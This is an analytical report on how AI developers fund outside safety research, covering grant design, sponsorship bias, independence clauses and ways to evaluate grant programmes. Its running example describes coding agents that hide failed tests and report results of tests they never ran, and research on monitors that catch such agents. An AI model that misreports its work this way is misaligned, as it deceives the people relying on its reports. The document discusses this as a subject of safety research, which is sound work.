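The gifts raised pay, especially at the top. After two years, the highest-paid employee earned 9% more than at comparable nonprofits, the next four earned 13.6% more, and other staff earned 5.8% more. If those raises were permanent but the extra donations were not, the five best-paid people would eventually receive 23 cents of every dollar of the gift and the donations that followed it. Walsh sees this as a possible sign of managers serving themselves, but she did not study whether better pay improved their work or kept them from leaving. Some of the extra pay may have addressed a real staffing problem, since about two-thirds of the charities that answered Humentum's question said that inadequate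 cost coverage left them unable to attract or keep suitably skilled staff.

Neither study provides much evidence about the People-First AI Fund. A typical Scott gift would pay for about nine months of the recipient's work, whereas the OpenAI Foundation expects its 2026 grants to cover at most 10% of a recipient's annual budget, or about five weeks. A grant of that size could pay for new computers or a consultant, but not for both a safe reserve and more staff.

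### What it costs to apply

Applicants spend time on a grant competition before anyone receives money. The OpenAI Foundation counted nearly 3,000 applications to the first People-First call, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported more than 3,000. If 3,000 organisations each spent 20 hours applying, at $50 an hour, they spent $3 million worth of time competing for $40.5 million.

| Hours per application | Cost to all applicants | Share of the $40.5 million |
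|---|---|---|
| 5 | $750,000 | 1.9% |
| 10 | $1.5 million | 3.7% |
| 20 | $3 million | 7.4% |
| 40 | $6 million | 14.8% |

Twenty hours may be an overestimate, since OpenGrants' *OpenAI Foundation Launches Groundbreaking $50 Million Grant Initiative* says the form had just four questions. But staff also have to agree on a plan and gather documents.

Each organisation still had good reason to apply. One that spent $1,000 of staff time had about a 7% chance of winning an average of $195,000, so an application was worth roughly $13,500 on average. On these numbers, organisations would gain on average by applying until there were about 40,000 applicants, who together would have spent as much as the fund was giving away. A funder therefore can't rely on applicants to stop when the competition becomes wasteful.

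A funder can reduce the time unsuccessful applicants spend by using a short first stage. If all 3,000 organisations spent three hours on a one-page form, and only 400 finalists spent another 17 hours on a full proposal, the total would fall from 60,000 hours to 15,800, or about $790,000. Coefficient Giving's 300-word first stage did this well. The Alignment Project asked its 800 or so applicants for up to 1,200 words, which is reasonable for grants that large. Reviewers who read only a page may rely more on polished writing and familiar names, so the form should ask for facts rather than a pitch.

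Funders could also hold a lottery among the applicants who meet a set standard. If reviewers judged that 600 of the 3,000 proposals were worth funding and the funder drew 208 of those at random, an applicant who was confident of meeting the standard would gain nothing by spending another week on the prose. Reviewers would also not have to argue over whether the 208th proposal was better than the 209th.

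A lottery discards useful information if reviewers can tell an excellent proposal from an adequate one. It suits a fund making many small grants to organisations that do different things. It would be a poor way to choose who builds a test for dangerous biological knowledge, because only a few teams could do that properly.

### What money doesn't buy a safety researcher

A safety laboratory with a healthy budget may still lack computing, access to models, experienced supervisors and staff who intend to stay.

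Cash can buy computing time, but developers often give credits instead. A laboratory with $100,000 in credits from one developer can't use them to test a competitor's model or pay the engineer who runs the experiments. Credits can also expire, and the developer can change its terms or retire the model. A team that has spent two years building tests around one company's API could then be unable to repeat its own results, even if the developer had no wish to punish it. A developer could also withdraw access as retaliation.

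OpenAI's fellowship and the Alignment Project offer computing and advice as well as credits, but they don't give recipients inside access to a developer. The four evaluators at OpenAI have that access, but the company chose them, and Apollo Research's terms cover only four months. A team that needs a month to learn the company's internal tools loses a quarter of that time and may never use the tools again.

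Supervision is hard to expand quickly. Suppose that ten senior researchers outside the companies can each supervise four newcomers. If funders pay for 60 fellowships, 20 fellows will have money but no supervisor to tell them when an experiment can't answer their question. The funders might get more research by paying for 40 fellows and using the savings to free the senior researchers from fundraising. More fellowships will produce more supervisors, but only after several years.

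Companies also compete for those people. Suppose the laboratory employs four researchers at $130,000 each and a developer offers each of them $300,000. Matching those offers would cost an extra $680,000 a year, nearly as much as the $750,000 the laboratory now spends on everything. Unrestricted money lets a laboratory raise salaries, but Walsh found an average rise of $2,700 for ordinary staff, which would make no difference to a researcher with such an offer.

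A researcher on a 12-month contract probably starts looking for her next job by the eighth month. A three-year contract would cost no more per year, and it might keep someone who would accept lower pay in return for independence.

A developer that funds outside researchers is also one of the employers most likely to hire them. When it recruits a grantee's best researcher halfway through a project, she may keep doing good safety work, but the public loses an independent critic and her old laboratory loses its project leader. Developers could include enough money in each grant to train a second person for every important role. They shouldn't agree not to hire grantees' researchers, because that would trap those researchers in worse-paid jobs.

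Community organisations need different support. A tenants' group that wants to test chatbots needs interpreters, a part-time technical adviser and money to pay members for their time before it can use model credits.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year terms | Keeping staff and planning long projects | The funder has less money free when priorities change |
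| Full indirect costs | Accounts, security, management and rent | Fewer projects from the same budget |
| Tapered exits | The drop in income when a grant ends | Less money in the last full year |
| Shared infrastructure | Services too expensive for one small team | Every user suffers if the provider fails |

Paying full indirect costs is the easiest form of funding to adopt because it works even for a one-year project grant. Funders should pay each recipient's actual rate where they can. Funding for Real Change reports that smaller organisations tend to have higher rates, so a flat 25% would still underfund some of them.

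Full payment only lets a recipient break even. The laboratory with three grants would no longer lose $90,000 a year, but it would have nothing left to build a reserve. Humentum therefore recommends making part of each project grant unrestricted. If funders added 10% to the laboratory's full costs, or $75,000 a year, it could build a reserve of three months' spending in two and a half years. Humentum also wants funders to pay for training in calculating and recovering costs, since many of the charities it studied were weak at this. Eckhart Queenan and colleagues warn that general operating support doesn't automatically strengthen an organisation, because managers first have to know which capabilities they need and what those cost.

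A tapered exit reduces a grant in steps instead of ending it all at once. It need not cost the funder more. Here are two ways to give a laboratory $600,000:

| Year | Level grant | Tapered grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 | $200,000 | $130,000 |
| 4 | Nothing | $70,000 |
| 5 | Nothing | Nothing |

With the level grant, the laboratory has to replace $200,000 in its fourth year or lose staff. With the taper, it has to find $70,000 in the third year, $130,000 in the fourth and the full $200,000 only in the fifth. But the taper funds less work in the third year, so it is worthwhile only if the laboratory has a realistic chance of finding other funders. The laboratory also has to know the schedule from the start so that it expects the first cut.

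Developers could taper in-kind support in the same way. They could give a year's notice before ending credits or access, and keep an old model available until researchers finish studies already under way.

Shared infrastructure would suit the many small teams in AI safety. Ten laboratories could share a finance office, a security team and a computing cluster. For work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the cluster would make the teams less dependent on any one developer's credits. It couldn't run models that developers don't release. The teams would also need a plan in case the provider of these shared services collapsed, as the Meridian Institute's closure showed. They would be no more independent if a single developer paid for all of it.

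Most of these remedies mean fewer recipients for the same money. If the OpenAI Foundation had promised each of its first People-First grantees the same sum every year for three years, it could have afforded only about 69 grantees instead of 208. Spreading money widely is defensible when a grant buys new equipment for a theatre, but a safety laboratory needs years to train its staff and learn from failed experiments. A developer would probably do better to support a third as many laboratories for three times as long.

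## Whether developer money changes what researchers find and say

A laboratory with three years of guaranteed funding from a developer can keep its staff and plan ahead, but it will also want the funding renewed. That may affect how its director words a worrying result or whether she criticises the developer in public. Sponsorship bias can therefore influence the laboratory's work even if nobody lies.

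### Four routes of influence

Developer money could steer which questions researchers ask, how they analyse the results and what they publish. People might also keep quiet about other matters because they fear losing funding or access. The table shows how each might happen at the six-person laboratory that studies coding agents.

| | At the laboratory | What unrestricted money would change |
|---|---|---|
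| Questions | It studies how to catch agents that hide failed tests, and nobody studies whether the agents are fit for release | The laboratory chooses the question, but the developer still chooses the laboratory |
| Analysis | It picks a definition of dishonesty that makes the agents look better | The developer has no method to approve |
| Publication | It publishes a reassuring result and leaves out an alarming one | The developer has no deliverable to review or reject |
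| Silence | Its director declines to comment on the developer's latest model | Very little, because she still hopes for another grant |

Even honest researchers can easily go wrong when analyzing results. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of reporting the result of a test it never ran, and the laboratory gives it each task three times. If one false report is enough to fail a task, the agent fails about 66% of tasks (1 − 0.7³). It fails about 22% if the rule requires two false reports, and under 3% if it requires three. A researcher could defend any of these rules, but one who hopes for another grant may be slightly more inclined to choose a lenient one.

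The terms of a grant affect how a developer can influence the research. A narrow call for proposals steers which questions researchers study. A developer can influence the analysis if it approves the method or holds the only data, and it can delay publication if it reviews drafts. Whether recipients stay silent depends on what they could lose later, such as a renewal, model access or a job, and the contract may mention none of these.

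A developer can also shift a field's conclusions without influencing any individual researcher. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. In a hypothetical field, ten laboratories each publish two papers a year on whether monitoring software catches dishonest agents. Six use methods that tend to give reassuring answers, so 12 of the 20 papers (60%) are reassuring. If a developer gives those six enough money to double their output, the share rises to 24 of 32 (75%). Unrestricted grants would have the same effect as project grants, because the developer only has to choose the recipients.

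### What studies of medicine and nutrition found

The most extensive evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research. According to Bosten and Kleinberg's *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), the review found that company-funded studies tended to favour the company. Bosten and Kleinberg also cite a review of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as studies without industry money to reach a favourable conclusion rather than an unfavourable one.

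Bias is only one possible explanation for these associations. A drug company is more likely to pay for a large trial when early results look good, so its trials might succeed more often even if everyone ran them fairly. That explanation works less well for tobacco. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Those scientists were studying the same question as independent scientists, so choosing favorable questions can't explain the difference. But the companies may have picked scientists who already doubted the link.

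Money given to a researcher may affect a study's results even if it doesn't fund that study. Bosten and Kleinberg cite research finding that lead investigators of randomised trials were more likely to report positive results if they had financial ties to a company. Developers may therefore not avoid bias by funding fellows rather than projects.

The effect of funding is probably not the same size in AI safety as in medicine. A drug trial usually compares a treatment with an alternative on an outcome that doctors already know how to measure. Safety researchers often have to invent the measure, which gives them more room to choose a convenient one. But a developer may welcome bad news about a model if it arrives early enough to fix the problem. It has less reason to welcome the same news after release, or evidence that the problem can't be fixed.

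### How technology companies have judged their own effects

Bak-Coleman and colleagues give examples from technology research, mostly on social media. They argue from these cases and present no new measurement, but one case shows in detail how analysis can bias a result.

Researchers often report a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as large as theirs if there were no real effect. Most fields treat a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In a study of whether its platform improved people's well-being, Meta used a threshold of 0.1 instead. Meta also collaborated with outside researchers on a study of the 2020 American election, which found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after the team adjusted for the many comparisons it had made, so the team reported no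 significant effect. The result would have counted as significant under the 0.1 threshold from the well-being study.

The adjustment was reasonable. A team that tests 20 unrelated outcomes should expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. But a company with a large research staff can use a lenient threshold for benefits in one study and a strict one for harms in another, and each choice will look sensible by itself.

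A study's design can also affect its conclusions. Twitter, now X, studied whether user-written notes slowed the spread of misleading posts, and found that people shared a post less once it had a note. But most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that measuring all sharing would have led to a very different conclusion.

Companies have also funded research that draws attention away from their products. Coca-Cola paid for research on inactivity as a cause of obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. These were real causes of disease, so the scientists could do honest and even important work while still helping their funders. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a similar pattern in technology companies' support for research on how users behave rather than on how the companies design their products.

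This criticism could apply to parts of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme. Protective equipment and better-defended hospitals would be valuable whoever caused the next emergency. But if most outside money goes to helping society withstand AI, researchers will have less to study whether developers should build or release a particular system.

### What researchers have counted in AI

Bosten and Kleinberg measured industry ties in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, by using software to label author affiliations on 58,687 papers from 2000 to 2024. Nearly 28% of the papers had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. Company authors were most common at EMNLP, a leading conference, where they appeared on 35% of papers, compared with 18% at workshops.

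The study counts any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected the work, and does not examine the papers' conclusions. It also misses the funding that matters most for outside safety research. A professor who depends on developer grants counts as an academic if she lists only her university as her affiliation.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines the funding acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors don't always acknowledge their funders.

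From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers met a standard for high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Companies may pick researchers who are already doing well, or give them enough computing power to run more impressive experiments. Other scientists may also pay more attention to work that a famous company supports. The study can't separate these explanations. If any of the difference comes from attention, though, companies gain more influence by choosing whom to fund, because the laboratories they choose publish more papers and those papers are more widely read.

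Gnewuch and Ruas also found that industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers more often than papers with different funding did. They call this insularity, but the difference was only about 2%, and teams working on the same large models would cite one another anyway. The data end in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, so they leave out most of the programmes developers now run.

Neither study is about safety. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research closer to the subject, which found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. That figure also measures ties rather than bias.

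For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them recruited through a conference, and interviewed 17. Respondents agreed that studies of real people produce valuable evidence, but said that a lack of time, money and access to participants held them back. Bo and colleagues did not measure developers' influence, but their results suggest how a well-meaning developer could narrow the questions researchers ask. API credits make it cheap to send a model 10,000 prompts, but can't be used to pay 500 people to talk to it for a month. A developer that gives mostly credits will therefore get more research on what models say and less on how they affect the people who use them.

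None of these researchers compared the conclusions of developer-funded safety studies with those of similar independently funded studies. Someone could do this by asking reviewers to rate both sets of papers without knowing who wrote or funded them. Any difference might still come from the kinds of researchers the developers chose to fund. A stronger test would be to give several teams the same model and question, and randomly choose which ones a developer pays.

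### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla make the harshest comparison in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which likens large technology companies' funding of AI research to tobacco companies' funding of health research. They compare NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, to an imagined huge health policy conference, partly about the harms of tobacco, where tobacco companies fund many of the speakers and much of the event. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reproduce Abdalla and Abdalla's finding that a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for a large technology company or received money from one. That finding counts a small award from ten years ago the same as a current salary.

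The tobacco industry's main achievement was delay. It could keep the argument about cigarettes going by paying for more research and pointing to the scientists who disagreed, without proving that cigarettes were safe. Casper and colleagues worry that AI companies could use calls for "evidence-based" policy in the same way. Their example is an article in which 17 authors argued that governments should demand strong evidence before adopting far-reaching AI rules. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta and founders of AI businesses, had company ties that the article did not disclose. The publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the authors or companies. The argument may still be right, but readers needed those details to judge how much weight to give the authors' agreement.

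In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) make a similar criticism of OpenAI's grants for mental health research. The company offered up to $2 million in total, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. The median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024, so OpenAI's whole budget would have paid for about three such grants. Matias and Epps argue that underfunded studies produce inconclusive results, which make a harm look more doubtful than it is.

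A developer could fund five small, honest studies of a real harm and easily end up with five papers that report no significant effect. For example, if heavy chatbot use raised the share of teenagers with thoughts of self-harm from 5% to 7%, a study comparing 200 heavy users with 200 others would find a statistically significant difference only about 13% of the time. Researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it.

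A small grant can still pay for other useful work, such as interviews or a set of test conversations that clinicians have graded. Making each grant six times larger would also make the researchers more dependent on OpenAI. It would be safer for an independent body to hold the money for a large study, provided that body stayed independent. The AI Safety Fund lost its independence when its outside manager closed.

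Matias and Epps describe another problem that better contracts wouldn't fix. In their own research, families who blamed a technology company for a relative's death refused to talk to scientists who took money from that company. A study can therefore lose its most important witnesses before it begins, even if the funder never interferes. This is a strong reason for some researchers to take no developer money.

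The tobacco comparison is weaker in other respects. Cigarette companies publicly denied that their product was dangerous, while several AI developers say openly that theirs could cause a catastrophe and pay people to study how. Independent scientists could also buy cigarettes and follow smokers for decades, but safety researchers can't buy an unreleased model, so some dangers would go unstudied if they refused all help from developers. This dependence makes cooperation more defensible, but it also gives AI developers a power over outside scientists that tobacco companies never had.

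### Research that needs a developer

Defenders of developer funding reply that much of the research couldn't happen without it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how data, computing power and talent have moved to private laboratories, which makes it harder for universities to examine or challenge the latest systems. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, for instance, depends on records that only OpenAI holds.

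This reply is a better argument for access than for payment. A developer could open its systems to a team funded by someone else, which would give the team one less reason to please the developer. Developer money is harder to replace when the work needs a lot of computing power or the field is too new for other funders to understand.

### When funded researchers embarrassed their funder

The other reply is that researchers do criticise the organisations that pay them. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, runs a Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute gets part of its money from the OpenAI Foundation, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. In October 2026 it rated OpenAI's new ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" and urged the company to stop marketing it to minors.

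The L.A. Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) says that researchers posed as teenagers and tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the product's launch in August, and that experts reviewed the answers. In one test, the researchers used more than a dozen accounts to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but only a handful of alerts reached the linked parents' accounts.

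In another test, three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental health prompts should trigger a crisis response. Engadget reports that the older version of ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases and the version for teenagers in only 23%. The version for teenagers also suggested a doctor or mental health professional less often, in 58% of answers compared with 68%.

OpenAI said the testing was flawed because most of it may have happened before parental controls were fully active. That could explain missing alerts, but it's harder to see why it would make the chatbot less likely to mention a hotline. Some safeguards did work, including the refusal of sexual role play.

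The episode shows that money from the OpenAI Foundation doesn't always buy silence, but not how often it does, since nobody hears about the reports that researchers decided not to write. The institute was also in an unusually strong position because it had other funders and a well-known parent organisation. Its researchers needed only ordinary accounts, so OpenAI had no special access to withdraw. A small laboratory that depends on one developer for access to an unreleased model would take a much bigger risk by speaking out.

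The two sides also agree on some regulation. Common Sense Media sponsored a California law on chatbot safety for children, and OpenAI endorsed it. The report found that ChatGPT failed tests based on three of the law's requirements.

### The terms of the children's research programme

A month later, at the Paris Peace Forum, OpenAI made its $2 million commitment to research on children. The National's *UAE among dozens of countries to sign AI safety declaration* (2026) reports a joint pledge of €8 million from OpenAI, Anthropic and AI safety organisations. ABC Color's *Más de 50 países se comprometen a situar derechos de infancia* (2026) lists Common Sense Media among the backers. OpenAI's $2 million is probably part of the €8 million, and would be a little over a fifth of it.

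The programme promises that research teams will control their conclusions, and OpenAI says that findings "will be published, including negative or inconclusive results". That is a stronger commitment than allowing researchers to publish. But a negative result in science often means that a study found no effect, and a developer would welcome a study that found chatbots had no effect on children's sleep. The promise protects the public only if it covers every study, including those that find harm.

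The promises also need to be in documents that a researcher could enforce. OpenAI says the safeguards are part of a charter, but Boursorama's *IA générative* (2026) reports that the charter is not binding. If a funder tried to delay an unwelcome paper, the team would need the same protection in its grant agreement. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI's announcement named no teams, gave no timetable and did not explain how the network would divide the money, so outsiders can't yet tell who will choose the studies.

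OpenAI's contribution is for measurement tools, which could shape many later studies. In the L.A. Times report, clinical reviewers thought much of the chatbot's crisis advice was sound, but many conversations lacked a needed referral. A tool that graded the quality of the advice would score ChatGPT for Teens fairly well, while one that counted referrals would score it poorly. The teams should therefore choose their measures without OpenAI's approval and publish them before anyone runs the tests.

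The network belongs to a coalition of governments that wants money from developers and also calls on them to open their models and data to independent researchers, according to El Balad's *إطلاق خارطة طريق لتحالف حقوق الطفل وحمايته في عصر الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). OpenAI doesn't offer researchers any data in its announcement. If researchers have to pose as children, as Common Sense Media's testers did, OpenAI can object that the tests don't reflect how its safeguards work in practice.

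### Refusing payment

Some evaluators try to avoid the problem by accepting access to developers' models but no fee. METR, one of the four organisations that OpenAI allowed to study its systems, has followed this policy. Such an evaluator doesn't lose any income from the developer if it publishes a damaging report, and readers have one less reason to doubt the report.

If an evaluator refuses the developer's money, someone else has to pay. When four researchers each earn $130,000 a year, a three-month evaluation costs $130,000 in salaries, plus computing and rent. If charities pay, the developer gets a useful service free, and the charities have less left for research that no company would support. The evaluator may also rely on donors whose own wealth depends on AI companies.

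Refusing payment also doesn't remove the fear of losing access. An evaluator known for its inside knowledge of frontier models would lose much of its value if developers stopped cooperating, so it might word its reports more gently. A law requiring developers to give qualified evaluators access would remove most of this pressure, while a voluntary agreement leaves it in place.

Developers can still put pressure on organisations that want neither money nor access from them. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to several nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI, which Elon Musk was suing at the time, said it wanted to find out whether he was funding or coordinating its critics. A company defending itself in court is entitled to look for relevant evidence, and a hidden link to Musk would have been worth knowing about. But a small nonprofit may have to spend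 thousands of dollars on lawyers to respond, and its donors and sources may worry about what it will hand over. A request limited to dealings with Musk would fit OpenAI's explanation far better than a request for a group's messages about proposed AI laws.

The director of a group that OpenAI funds may also become more careful after watching the company subpoena its critics' documents, even if nobody at OpenAI ever mentions her grant.

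### Clauses that would protect independence

A good contract can prevent some of these pressures. The table lists clauses that a developer could put in any grant, restricted or unrestricted.

| Clause | What it protects | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The team may publish without permission after a 30-day check for security risks and personal data | Results the developer dislikes | Stop the developer from claiming that ordinary evidence is a security risk |
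| The team publishes its main measures and analysis plan before it sees the data | The analysis | Repair a weak design, or plan for a discovery nobody expected |
| A public register lists every funded study and when its results are due | Readers, who can see which results are missing | Show which proposals the developer turned down |
| The developer pays in advance and can't recover money because of a finding | The current grant | Remove the hope of another grant |
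| The team keeps its model access for a fixed period, whatever it publishes | Criticism during that period | Guarantee access to the next model |
| The team may criticise the developer and speak to regulators | Speech about matters outside the project | Make a cautious director speak |
| The team discloses money, credits and recent jobs with developers | Readers, who can judge the source | Make the work less biased |

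The publication clause needs someone to settle disputes. Even under terms like Apollo's, which allow redactions for confidentiality but not for bad news, people can reasonably disagree about whether a passage qualifies. The contract could name an outside expert with security clearance to read the disputed passage and decide within two weeks. If the developer raised no objections in the first 30 days, the team could publish everything.

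An analysis plan works best when researchers already know what they are looking for. If the laboratory had committed to counting hidden test failures, its discovery that agents claimed to have run tests they hadn't would fall outside the plan. The laboratory should still publish the discovery, labelled as exploratory, and then test it on fresh tasks using a rule chosen in advance. A contract that forbade any departure from the plan would protect the planned analysis but prevent the laboratory from pursuing the better question.

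Disclosure is the easiest clause to adopt. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the main association for language-processing research doesn't require authors to state their conflicts of interest, and suggest adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form. For safety research, authors should also list free credits, privileged access and current discussions about jobs with developers. Readers can then discount a finding, but they have no reliable way of knowing by how much, and they may discount good work unfairly.

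The hope of renewal is the hardest pressure to remove by contract. A developer could promise to let an independent panel decide on renewal, or rule out a second grant. Ruling out renewal would make the current grantee bolder, but a new laboratory would lose its funding just as it had trained its staff. An independent panel is better for long projects, provided the developer can't replace its members after an unfavorable report.

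A laboratory can also protect itself by limiting how much it takes from any one developer. If it spends $750,000 a year and sets the limit at 20% of that, it can accept up to $150,000 from each. It could lose one developer's money without closing, though it might have to let a researcher go. Few new laboratories have enough other funders to set such a limit in their first year, so a developer that values their independence could reduce its grant as other donors arrive.

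## How to tell whether a grant programme worked

A funder needs to know whether a laboratory's findings did any good and whether they would have appeared without the grant. Even a laboratory that is free to publish whatever it finds can produce nothing that anyone uses.

### From money to less harm

A safety grant protects people only if the money pays for work, the work produces findings or services, somebody changes what they do as a result, and that change prevents harm. The table shows these steps for a $200,000 grant to the six-person laboratory that studies coding agents.

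| Stage | In this example | What an evaluator can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The developer pays $200,000 | The sum and the date |
| Work | A researcher tests agents for a year | Salaries, computing bills and the number of tests |
| Findings | Agents often report results for tests they never ran | The paper, the dataset, and whether another team gets the same result |
| Changed practice | Three developers start checking for false reports | Published test procedures, or staff who will confirm the change |
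| Less harm | Fewer companies install faulty software | Failure rates, where companies record them, though many other things affect those rates |

Success at an early stage is weak evidence of success at the last one. Suppose the laboratory has an 80% chance of finishing its study, a finished study has a 50% chance of finding something useful, developers have a 20% chance of acting on a useful finding, and their action has a 25% chance of preventing serious harm. The chance of all four is 2% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25), but a funder that measured success by finished studies would expect to report a rate of 80%.

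How much an evaluator can measure depends on how common the harm is. Tenants ask chatbots about eviction every day, so an evaluator could count wrong answers before and after a fix, and perhaps check whether fewer tenants missed a court date. But nobody can count the pandemics that a biosecurity test prevented, so for rare disasters an evaluator can usually measure only changes in practice, such as a developer delaying a release because its model scored too high on the Virology Capabilities Test.

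### Why counts mislead

Papers and people reached are easy to count, but strong applicants might have done much of the work without a grant. A funder can estimate what its grants added by comparing the change in output at funded and rejected laboratories. Suppose funded laboratories published an average of five papers in the two years before a grant and six in the two years after, while rejected ones went from three and a half to four. Output rose by one paper at the funded laboratories and half a paper at the rejected ones, so the grants probably added about half a paper each. Comparing only the two years after the grants would give an estimate of two papers each.

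*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) illustrates the problem with counting people reached. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, many of them to individuals working on AI safety, had given $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but thought its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which is hard to measure. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters, so he might have made some of the videos without the grant.

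Counting outputs does more damage when funding depends on the count. Suppose a laboratory spends 60 of every 100 working days on papers and 40 helping developers fix the faults it finds. If its next grant depends on the number of papers, it might spend 90 days on papers and only 10 helping developers. Its funder would see output rise by half, while the help that made the findings useful fell by three quarters.

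Economists call this a multitask problem. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good, objective measures of output and its workers respond strongly to incentives. If pay depends only on the part of the job the employer can measure, workers neglect the rest. For a funder, the equivalent of a fixed wage is a grant whose size and renewal don't depend on the number of papers produced. The funder can still count papers to learn about the programme. But fixed pay works only if the recipient wants to do the unmeasured work for its own reasons, so the funder has to choose recipients carefully.

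### Comparing near misses with near winners

A funder can estimate what its money added by following the applicants it narrowly turned down. The method, which statisticians call regression discontinuity, works like this:

1. Reviewers score every application, and the funder draws a line where the money runs out.
2. An evaluator picks out the applicants within a few points of the line on either side. They should be of similar quality, because a point or two is mostly luck.
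3. The evaluator follows both groups for several years, using sources that cover everyone. Grant reports won't do, because only the winners write them.
4. If results jump at the line, the jump is the estimated effect of the grant.

Funders don't always stick to their own ranking, so the evaluator may have to correct for exceptions. If 90% of applicants just above the line got a grant, and 10% of those just below did too, the two groups differ by only 80 percentage points in funding. If those above the line published 0.8 more papers on average, the evaluator would estimate that a grant adds one paper (0.8 ÷ 0.8).

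Jacob and Lefgren (2011) applied this approach to the NIH in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*. They studied all applications for its standard research grants from 1980 to 2000, including the unsuccessful ones. A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%, which implies that a similar scientist without the grant would have published about 14 papers.

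Jacob and Lefgren think their result fits a competitive market in which scientists who lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere. If so, they compared NIH funding with other funding, not with no funding. Their result therefore doesn't show that a biomedical paper costs $1.7 million. The comparison is right for a funder asking what difference it made to its own grantees, but it understates the benefit to science as a whole, because when the NIH pays for one scientist, the other funder can support somebody else.

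Rejected applicants can't always find other funding. In *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, Williams reports that young scientists who scored just below the cutoff for an award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it, partly because they applied for less. Young safety researchers may be more like these scientists than like established NIH applicants, so a first grant could matter more to them than the 7% suggests.

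An evaluator also has to track all applicants, including those who leave the field. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) studied more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programmes in four countries. According to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, applicants who narrowly missed funding and applied again had a higher citation impact than those who narrowly won it and applied again. Rejected scientists may have been more likely to return if their research had gone well in the meantime, in which case the comparison would have left out those who had struggled. RoRI thinks this explanation is more likely than the idea that failure spurs people on.

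The method also measures only how a grant affects borderline applicants. The best applicants may need the grant less because other funders also want to support them, or they may make better use of it.

### Drawing lots

Besides saving applicants time, a lottery gives a cleaner comparison between funded and unfunded applicants. Reviewers can still fund the clearly excellent applications outright and draw lots only among the middling ones. Because the winners in that middle group are chosen at random, any later difference between them and the losers beyond what chance would produce comes from the grant.

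The funder probably loses little by choosing at random among applications near the funding cutoff. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* finds that, among funded grants that had scored in the top 20%, the scores explained only about 1% of the differences in productivity. Grants in the top 2% did attract significantly more citations, which is a reason to fund the very best applications without a lottery.

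New Zealand's Health Research Council has used such a lottery since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and received 6% more citations. But the plausible range for papers ran from 33% fewer to 39% more, which includes the 7% increase from the NIH study. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, told HERC, the Oxford health economics centre involved in the study, that the results were inconclusive but an important proof of concept. He and Adrian Barnett are now analysing a larger source of evidence, the lottery that the British Academy has used for its small research grants since 2022, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*.

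### How small an effect a fund could detect

An evaluator can work out before a lottery whether the study will be large enough. Its power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Evaluators commonly want 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The smallest effect they can then expect to detect is roughly:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(1/number funded + 1/number unfunded)

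The effect is in standard deviations, which measure how much applicants normally differ from one another. If the number of papers per applicant had a standard deviation of 5, an effect of 0.4 would mean two extra papers.

| Funded | Unfunded | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.40 |
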